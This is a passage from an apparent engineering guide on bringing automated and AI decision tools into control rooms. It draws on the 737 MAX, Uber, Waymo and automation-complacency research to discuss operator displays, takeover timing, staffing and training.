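Surprises are also common in ordinary flying, but they rarely do harm. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used a survey that asked 200 airline pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported a surprise. *Automation surprise*, by de Boer and Hurts, used the same survey to estimate that each pilot has about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage.

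De Boer and Dekker used the answers to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that people trust the automation too much, pay it less attention and lose situation awareness. Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed that people keep fitting what they see to their current understanding until the mismatch is so large that they have to revise it. An organisation that accepts the first explanation will try to make operators less complacent, while one that accepts the second will try to make the tool easier to understand and will have operators practise with ambiguous and conflicting information.

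The survey results seemed to support the second explanation. After the surprise, 59% of the pilots trusted the automation as much as before, whereas the first explanation implies that a single failure can reduce trust considerably. In 89% of cases, the pilots had noticed the problem without help from an alert or a colleague. 63% cited a system malfunction as a cause, 24% wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. Real malfunctions are rare in aviation, so De Boer and Dekker interpreted most of the reported ones as systems that worked correctly but in ways the pilot did not understand.

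This interpretation is plausible, but nobody checked the individual cases. The percentages are also hard to compare because they seem to have different denominators. De Boer and Dekker's 12% for excessive trust or complacency is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots selected, while their 19% for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of the 180 surprises. If so, the comparable figure for excessive trust is 21%, and pilots blamed it slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

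De Boer and Dekker define a surprise as a mismatch that the crew discovers only after noticing strange behaviour. Pilots who never noticed a mismatch had nothing to report, so the finding that most pilots who reported one had noticed it themselves is not very informative. The eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, could count changes that pilots missed. Both explanations may well be right for different cases. Whoever introduces a tool should therefore ask operators what has surprised them and also look for changes they miss.

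### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that Boeing had added because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked.

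MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a large angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. When the sensor was faulty, the reading stayed high and the cycle repeated.

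Boeing had not disclosed MCAS to the pilots, so their training could not cover it. They did already have a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that keeps moving when it shouldn't. The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, cut off the stabiliser's electric motor with two switches, and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), the captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, warning that the aircraft might be about to stall, and caution lights came on. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. The first officer found the controls too heavy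 to hold, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used the cutoff switches to turn off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew flew on to Jakarta.

Afterwards, the captain reported that the speed trim system, an older automatic function that MCAS extended, had been running in the wrong direction. He seems to have attributed the aircraft's behaviour to the closest function he knew about. He told an engineer about the conflicting speed and altitude readings, but not about the shaking column or the cutoff switches. The airline did not fix the fault before the next flight.

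On that flight, Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's column shook, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed on radar. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. It stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were extended, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

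Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered an expanded version of the runaway stabiliser procedure. It described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The expanded procedure was in force when Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off the following March and its left sensor failed. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the column. According to KNKT, citing the preliminary Ethiopian report, they found that the manual adjustment was not working. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed brief electric movements of the stabiliser, which suggests that the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.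 All 157 people on board died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had learned. Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator and classed it as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". But the simulation only moved the stabiliser and did not reproduce a faulty sensor, so the pilots felt the nose go down without the shaking column or the warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

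The pilots on all three flights had to deal with these at the same time. In the NTSB's view, several simultaneous alerts increase workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert and indication that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. A plant could likewise check what else would happen if a sensor feeding its tool failed. If that sensor also supplies three alarms and a trend display, the operator will have to recognise the tool's error while the alarms and display are also misleading her.

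MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It also had a serious design fault. KNKT found that its only source of data on the Lion Air flight was one faulty sensor. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the accident. The case therefore cannot show how much harm came from introducing MCAS without telling pilots. Better training could have helped them recognise what was happening, but it would not have corrected the sensor or stopped the repeated movements. The Ethiopian crew's use of the cutoff switches also suggests that knowing what to do may not be enough if a crew acts too late.

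### What the operator needs to see

These cases suggest that an operator should be able to learn five things from a tool's display without searching. The table's middle column shows how the column tool might present them.

| Operator's question | On the column tool's display | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | "Automatic: closing steam valve, 62% to 58%" | Pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was in control at 40 knots |
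| What data is it using? | Laboratory result and its age; any sensors that disagree | MCAS acted on one sensor that read 20 degrees higher than the other |
| What will it do next? | "Will stop adjusting steam at 23:00 unless a new result arrives" | The aircraft flew past the start of its programmed descent |
| What are its limits? | "Forecast unreliable until 01:00: feed changed" | The computer abandoned the vertical speed that pilots had chosen |
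| How do I stop it? | One switch, with confirmation that the operator now controls the valve | Fourteen of the 20 pilots in the simulator believed in at least one wrong way to leave the automatic approach mode |

The question about what the tool will do next is particularly important because displays usually show only the current state. In the example of the late laboratory result, a warning at half past ten would give the operator time to telephone the laboratory or take over the steam before the tool stopped adjusting it. For the last question, the confirmation should show an operator who presses a switch that the valve is under her control, not just that the tool has registered her request. Otherwise she could believe she has stopped the tool while another function is still moving the valve.

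Displaying all of the tool's information would make the important change harder to find, especially when operators are already dealing with alarms. The best place for the tool's mode is beside the steam valve reading, which the operator checks anyway. The pilots in the eye-tracking experiment watched the flight readings closely, so a mode indication on its own panel is probably in the wrong place.

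### Whether displays and explanations help

The cockpit studies are better at identifying weak displays than at showing how much a stronger one would help, because none of those described here compared the same failure with two different displays. The pilots who missed mode changes also had gaps in their knowledge, so a clearer indication might have helped only those who could interpret it. The NTSB recommended systems that help pilots find the most important action when several alerts appear. This is a sensible response to the accidents, but its report does not include a test of such a system.

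Designers of AI tools often want to add an explanation, such as a list of the readings that most influenced a recommendation. This can be useful when it gives the operator something to check. If the column tool lists a laboratory result from six hours ago, she may know the feed has changed since then.

Explanations are less useful in a silent failure. Suppose a fouled temperature sensor gives a steady false reading, and the tool explains that it is leaving the steam flow unchanged because the temperature is stable. The explanation describes the tool's calculation correctly, but it makes the wrong advice more convincing. To detect the error, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a second thermometer or a recent laboratory sample.

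An explanation can also improve average performance while making failures harder to detect. Take an invented test in which a tool gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct judgements in total | 78 | 85 |

Explanations make the operators more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. Their total score rises because most of the advice is good, but they catch fewer of the errors, so the total alone would make the explanations look successful. A plant that wants explanations to help with failures has to count accepted errors separately, and its test has to include enough wrong recommendations to do so.

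### Learned models and language models

The cockpit systems in these studies had many modes, but their designers could list them. Sarter and Woods could list the ways a system could enter OPEN DESCENT, and an instructor could teach them. Nobody can write such a list for the errors of a model trained on data. The model may be less accurate when feed, temperature and flow combine in a way that was rare in its training data, even though each reading is normal.

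When the process moves into such a region, the display may still show "automatic" because the tool's mode has not changed. The forecast looks as precise as before and no rule triggers a warning, so a better mode display would not help. The plant can add a warning for inputs unlike those in the training data, although this will miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. It can also plot recent forecasts against the laboratory results for the same period, so that the operator can see whether the tool is drifting, but only once those results arrive.

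Language models present a further difficulty because many choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question may get different answers. A small change in wording can also change the answer. An operator who asks whether she can restart the return pump might get one answer, and her colleague another five minutes later. Engineers can often reduce the randomness, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. For a question like the one about the pump, the assistant should show the relevant passage of the approved procedure, and the crew should follow that passage instead of the assistant's summary. A shared log of questions and answers would at least let colleagues see when they are working from different advice.

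A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. The operator should treat the explanation as another claim to check.

Conversation also makes it easier to mistake a reply for an action. In the simulator, Sarter and Woods saw several pilots enter a new target without activating a mode that would pursue it, and then wonder why the aircraft did not respond. They thought these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would have understood that they wanted to fly to the target. Similarly, if the column operator types "keep the purity above 99% tonight" and the assistant replies "Understood", she may reasonably think that the steam control has a new target. The display should show her the control system's actual target and whether anything is working towards it.

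## Planning how operators take over when the tool fails

Clear displays help operators predict what a tool will do, but it will still fail sometimes, and operators then need another way to run the process. A takeover plan should state how the operator will find out about the failure, what she will use instead of the tool, and whether she will have enough time to take over. The plan should also cover failures in which the tool doesn't switch itself off, since these include the ones that are hardest to notice.

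### Four kinds of failure

A tool can stop working altogether (an outage) or keep producing wrong output without an alarm (a silent failure). It can also lose accuracy gradually as equipment wears and raw materials change, or calculate correctly from bad data, such as readings from a fouled sensor.

Gradual loss of accuracy and bad data may not set off an alarm either, so from the console they can look just like a silent failure. They need their own entries in the plan because different people can detect them and the fallbacks differ. For the column tool, the plan might look like this:

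| Failure | What the operator sees | Who can notice, and from what independent signal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The forecast disappears or freezes | The operator, from a timer outside the tool that sounds when updates stop | Steam control by hand, using the plant's ordinary instruments |
| Silent failure | A normal-looking forecast that is wrong | The operator, from a laboratory sample or the temperatures along the column | Steam control by hand, with more frequent samples |
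| Gradual loss of accuracy | Forecasts that get slightly worse each week | The engineer responsible for the tool, from a running comparison with laboratory results | Using the tool only where it is still accurate, or withdrawing it |
| Correct tool, bad data | A sensible response to a false reading | The operator or an instrument technician, from a second sensor that does not feed the tool | Steam control by hand, using the second sensor |

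A signal is independent only if the fault that affects the tool cannot also affect the signal. A confidence score that the tool calculates from a bad reading will not show that the reading is bad, and a status light that the tool's own computer controls may stay green when that computer freezes.

Bad data can also make manual control unreliable. An operator who takes over from the tool but reads the same fouled thermometer will probably make the same mistake. The plan should therefore specify which other thermometer to use.

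Gradual loss of accuracy is almost impossible to notice during a single shift. Suppose laboratory results normally scatter around the forecast by about 0.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), and the forecast has drifted by 0.2 points. No single result will look unusual. But if the laboratory takes six samples a day, the average of a week's 42 differences has a standard error of 0.3/√42, or about 0.05 points, so a drift of 0.2 points stands out. An engineer who plots the weekly average will see the drift long before the operators do.

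A tool's advice can also be unusable even when it is correct. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures while a tool is still being designed. The analyst takes each point at which the tool passes information to a person and asks a set of questions, such as whether a small change in the input makes a large difference to the output. In the paper's invented example, an AI tool recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendation might keep changing, or take a controller too long to understand. If this happens repeatedly, controllers may start ignoring the tool, or follow its advice without understanding it.

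The method is conceptual and includes no data on how often such failures occur. Its suggested remedy for unstable advice is to make the tool keep its recommendation until the input has changed by a set amount.

### Whether there is enough time

A fallback is only useful if the operator can reach it before harm occurs. The test is

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time from the first detectable sign to harm.

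The time to act has to include the time the remedy needs to take effect. The first detectable sign should be one the operator will reliably notice, usually an alert. A small movement on a trend display counts only if the operator would be looking at it.

Suppose a fault makes the column tool open the steam valve too far, and the column's safety valve will release vapour 180 seconds later. A pressure alert sounds after 60 seconds, which leaves 120. The operator needs 20 seconds to notice the alert among her other work, 75 to work out that the tool is responsible, and 40 to close the valve by hand and stop the pressure rising. That makes 135 seconds, so she is 15 seconds short. The plant could try several changes:

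| Change | Seconds available | Seconds needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 135 | −15 |
| Louder alert, noticed in 10 seconds | 120 | 125 | −5 |
| Simpler switch to manual, action in 20 seconds | 120 | 115 | +5 |
| Display that names the faulty input, diagnosis in 50 seconds | 120 | 110 | +10 |
| Alert after 30 seconds | 150 | 135 | +15 |
| Lower throughput, harm after 210 seconds | 150 | 135 | +15 |
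| Earlier alert and better display together | 150 | 110 | +40 |

Alerting operators earlier closes the gap but causes more false alarms. Making the alert louder, which is probably what people would suggest first, does not close it.

The operator could also act before she understands the problem. If the procedure is to switch the steam to a fixed low setting whenever this alert sounds, she needs only 20 seconds to notice the alert and 40 to act, which leaves 60 seconds to spare. She can diagnose the fault afterwards. This works only if someone has established in advance that the low setting is safe whatever the cause.

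A small positive margin is not enough, because people's times vary. Suppose the better display cuts the average to 110 seconds, and times are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The operator will still exceed 120 seconds in about 31% of takeovers. With the earlier alert as well, she has 150 seconds and will exceed that in about 2%. The plant should therefore take its figures from timed drills with ordinary night crews and look at the slow results as well as the average. Practising takeovers also helps reduce the times.

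### What driving studies found

Most of the available data on takeover times comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

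Experiments that compared two conditions directly give a better idea of what affects takeover time. On average, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available, and 1.33 seconds longer when they were using a handheld device. They were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although few studies made this comparison.

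Drivers who have more time seem to use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow takeover does not necessarily mean that the driver could not have acted faster. A fast takeover may be unsafe, since some studies found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing drivers to take over deserves more effort than inventing new kinds of takeover request.

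These averages are a poor basis for deciding how much time is safe. Accidents depend on the slowest responses, and the averages exclude participants who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most tested people more than once, which makes their responses faster. The researchers say their analysis cannot support general guidelines on a safe amount of time.

The takeover times from the driving studies, in seconds, apply even less well to a control room. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, and the car responds at once. The column operator has to work out the state of the plant from many readings, may need a technician to check a valve, and then has to wait for the process to respond. The studies also stop timing when the driver first touches the controls. For the column operator, the equivalent might be switching to manual, with most of the work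 still to do.

The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues is closer to control-room work because participants received no request to take over, but the students' times would not apply to a chemical plant either, so each plant needs to measure its own. The driving results are more useful for identifying which factors to examine, such as practice, competing tasks and the form of the alert.

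### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system, which was still in development, was controlling the car. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

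| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | System plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
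| 1.2 | System identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering disengages the system | Takes the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered such people.

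Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the system would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to take over. The fastest average takeover time in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds, and even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have been too late for most drivers. The only sign early enough to act on was the pedestrian herself, whom the operator could have seen throughout the final 5.6 seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

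The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. The investigators gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber had used in-car video to identify 18 operators who broke its phone rule. But it checked the video infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and the investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

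Uber had removed two other safeguards, both built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency and set which brake commands took priority, so Volvo's safeguards could stay on.

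The other safeguard was a second operator. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording simpler, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second operator might well have noticed the phone, but we cannot assume that they would have seen the pedestrian, because watching the road was not their job.

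The crash involved an unfinished automated system whose fallback was a person watching it. It is strong evidence that such a fallback can fail when nobody checks that it works, but a single crash is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### When every machine asks at once

The cases so far involve an operator taking over from one tool. Many organisations want one person to support a large number of machines, which works as long as the machines need help at different times. A storm, a power cut or a software fault can make them all need help at once. This is called common-cause demand, and it cannot be predicted from average workload.

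Suppose one operator supports 30 delivery robots. Each robot asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. That makes six requests and 12 minutes of work an hour, so the operator appears to have plenty of time. Then a network fault stops all 30 robots at once:

| | One operator | Five operators |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before someone starts on a request | 29 minutes | 5 minutes |
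| Wait for the last robots | 58 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to clear all requests | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

With *N* requests, *c* operators and *s* minutes per request, the average wait is *s*(*N*/*c* − 1)/2, as long as *N* divides evenly by *c*. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on where the robots have stopped, since ten minutes may be harmless on a wide pavement but dangerous on a level crossing.

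The calculation is optimistic if the cause persists. Suppose each robot runs into the same problem again ten minutes after receiving help. Even with no waiting, it makes a new request every 12 minutes, so 30 robots generate 150 requests an hour. At two minutes each, those requests take 300 minutes of work. Five operators would then be busy all the time and could never catch up after a delay.

Extra staff help only if they can start work before the queue becomes dangerous. The organisation can also sort requests by urgency or let an operator answer a group of similar requests with one decision. Grouping saves a lot of time, but a mistake affects every request in the group.

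### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo was running driverless taxis in the city. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests rose sharply and a backlog built up. The delays added to congestion.

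City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. The summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 vehicles stalled and at least three directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles and first responders had moved two more.

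The figure of 1,500 vehicles may be too high. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The same vehicle could have stopped more than once. But Waymo and the officials agree that a surge in requests caused the delays, so the case still supports the idea of common-cause demand.

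It is harder to judge whether Waymo had enough staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. These figures date from two months after the power cut, and at the hearing the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Nobody outside the company can work out the queue, because the company hasn't disclosed how quickly the requests arrived or how long each took.

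Waymo's remote workers differ from control-room operators because they answer requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles. The vehicles also asked for help as designed and do not seem to have had any of the four kinds of failure described above. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the vehicles' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said after the event that it was adjusting them to its current scale. A precaution that suits a small fleet can overwhelm the people supporting a large one, so the time test needs repeating as the number of machines grows.

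The surge also overloaded the telephone line that emergency services use to reach Waymo, when the city most needed it. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency management department as saying that dispatchers called the line 31 times. A California law passed in 2024 gave companies until July 2026 to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

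Some taxis were also blocking others, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out. This made matters worse because workers might have needed to free particular vehicles first. The right order may be hard to work out when each request reaches a worker separately. Simple queue calculations like the one for the delivery robots also leave out this blocking.

Waymo has since given its vehicles information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. The vehicle change is sensible, but it only reduces requests caused by power cuts. The next surge might come from a flood or a mobile network failure, so the company would still need enough people to handle unforeseen demand.

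### What one shift must tell the next

A takeover can also go wrong because the person taking over started work an hour earlier. The tool may look normal to her even though her colleague spent half the night correcting it. Colleagues already exchange news about the process at a shift change, and they need to add the state of the tool:

- its current mode, and who or what is controlling the steam
- any input that is missing, late or suspect, and which instrument to use instead
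- what it got wrong during the shift, and how the operator found out
- any recommendation that the operator rejected, with the reason
- any limits on its use, and when they end
- whether the fallback is available, including the people it needs

The entry for the column might read: "Tool advising only since 02:10. Top thermometer reads two degrees low; use the spare. Ignore purity forecasts until the technician has replaced the faulty thermometer. No laboratory cover until 06:00." The last sentence is easy to forget, but without laboratory cover the next operator cannot check a forecast against a sample.

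The operators should also discuss faults that the tool may be hiding, such as the sticking valve. The outgoing operator can point out that the valve has moved from 58% to 71% open while the feed stayed the same. The incoming operator should then confirm the mode and valve position on the control system herself, because the tool may have changed mode since her colleague wrote the note. It's best not to switch modes during the conversation.

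A shared record of the tool's mistakes also helps the engineer check whether the tool is gradually losing accuracy. Three crews may each see one bad forecast in a week and dismiss it, but the engineer can see all three in the record. If the plant has set an error limit for withdrawing the tool, the engineer can also use the record to tell when the tool has reached it.

### Staffing cuts and the fallback

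An organisation that cuts staff because a tool saves time may lose the people it needs when the tool fails. The decision can look right for months because the organisation benefits from the saving on every normal shift and doesn't see the loss until a failure.

Before the plant in the example introduced its tool, the operator had 55 minutes of work to do in the hour after a change of feed. Suppose the plant now asks her to run a second, identical column because the tool does most of the trimming. If the tool fails just after both columns change feed, she will have 110 minutes of work to do in an hour. One server may run the tool for both columns, in which case she would lose its help with both at once.

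Removing a colleague can also lengthen the takeover. With the pressure alert, the operator might diagnose the fault in 75 seconds only because someone else is answering the telephone and dealing with other alarms. If she needs 100 seconds when she is alone, the total rises from 135 seconds to 160, and the shortfall from 15 to 40. The plant would have to recalculate any improvement that assumed two people were present.

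An off-duty operator who lives half an hour away can be called in to help during an outage that lasts all night, but she can't arrive in time for a fault that causes harm in three minutes. The plan should therefore specify who is needed in the first few minutes and who can relieve them later. The first group has to be on site and free to leave their other work. The plant should keep those positions until the remaining crew has shown, in a timed drill without the tool, that it can manage the worst hour on its own.

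## Training operators and keeping their manual skill

Before the tool enters service, night crews need to learn how to run the column without it and how to recognise a failure. Afterwards they need regular practice, because a tool that works well gives them few chances to use these skills.

### What to teach before first use

Training should begin with the information the tool receives. The column tool receives temperatures, flows and laboratory results. It has no data on the sticking valve or on the technician who is about to isolate a pump, and it has the composition of the new tank only if someone enters it. An operator who knows this can work out many of the situations in which the forecast will be wrong, including some the trainer never thought of. The supplier has to disclose enough about the tool to make this possible, which Boeing did not do with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

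She also needs to see the tool's typical errors. Telling her it is 95% accurate is little help if she can't tell which 5% to worry about. A plant that has done shadow running will have a record of forecasts and the laboratory results that followed. The trainer can pick 30 cases, ten of them wrong, ask her which forecasts she would follow, and then show her the results. The trainer should mention that errors are much rarer in service than in this sample, or she may distrust the tool altogether.

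To check the tool independently, the operator needs to know which thermometer does not feed it and how to interpret what she finds. Switching the tool off is a physical routine that she should practise on her own console until she no longer has to look for the switch. The routine includes confirming that she now controls the valve and checking how far open it is.

The course should start with working without the tool, even though this seems the least urgent item while everyone already runs the column by hand. Later recruits who learn with the tool switched on will have no manual skill to return to, which is the problem Bainbridge raised.

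### Briefings, courses, simulators and live shifts

| Method | What it can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | What data the tool uses, what has changed in the procedures, answers to operators' own questions | Any skill that needs practice |
| Online course | The same facts for every crew at any hour, and judgement on recorded cases | Time pressure, and working with colleagues |
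| Simulator practice | Rare failures on demand, takeovers, and running the process without the tool | Whatever the simulation gets wrong about the plant, and the tedium of a long quiet shift |
| Supervised live work | The real pace of the plant, with its interruptions | Rare failures, unless one happens to occur |

Operators can pass a test on the briefing and the online course without ever having taken back control of the steam from the tool. Plant managers in a hurry will still be tempted to end the training after these two steps, because neither needs a simulator or a second person on shift.

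Supervised live work prepares operators better for ordinary shifts, but it is unreliable for teaching them about failures. Suppose the tool gives a seriously wrong forecast about once in every 200 hours, at random. An operator who spends three twelve-hour shifts under supervision has only about a 16% chance of seeing one. She would need about 600 hours, or 50 shifts, for a 95% chance. The trainer therefore has to create the failures, on a simulator or by replaying recorded data with an error added.

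### Practising with an aid that fails

Psychologists in Berlin have tested whether trainees need to experience failures or can simply be told about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. They measured complacency by how much information people looked up to verify the aid's advice. Exposing trainees to rare failures of the aid made them significantly less complacent. People who followed the aid's false advice tended to be more complacent than those who didn't. The experimenters thought this training reduced the risk but might not remove it.

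A second experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, shows more precisely what people learn. It used a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong, named the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could lead people to make omission errors, where they overlook a fault because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice.

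The participants, who were engineering students, first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid. The trainers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the trainers told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, and it handled nine faults correctly before its first failure in that session.

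| Result in the test | Only warned about failures | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a false diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The warning alone did little good. The students who had only been warned learned from the first missed alarm, since they did almost as well as the others on the second, but in a real plant that first missed alarm would come with a real fault.

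Practice with missed alarms did not help anyone reject the false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the group, students who experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent. In both cases, the benefit was limited to the kind of failure the students had practised. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of each of an aid's main functions.

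Looking up more information did not always lead to the right answer. A fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had first called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Trainers should therefore ask operators what a reading means, as well as whether they looked at it.

The students were tested in small groups straight after training, so the experiments cannot show how long the benefit lasts or how large it would be for experienced operators. The aid was also simpler than a learned model. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from relying too much on an aid's advice. This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing failures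 makes some errors less common, but the plant still needs independent alarms and enough time for operators to take over.

Training on the column tool therefore needs a separate exercise for each kind of failure in the takeover plan. An operator who has practised only outages may be good at noticing a blank screen but no better than before at questioning a plausible forecast.

### The USS John S. McCain

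Unlike the Berlin students, who knew how to use their controls, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain did not understand the ship's touch-screen controls for steering and thrust well enough. Conventional software ran these controls. On 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when the crew believed they had lost steering. While they tried to regain control, the destroyer turned to port into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

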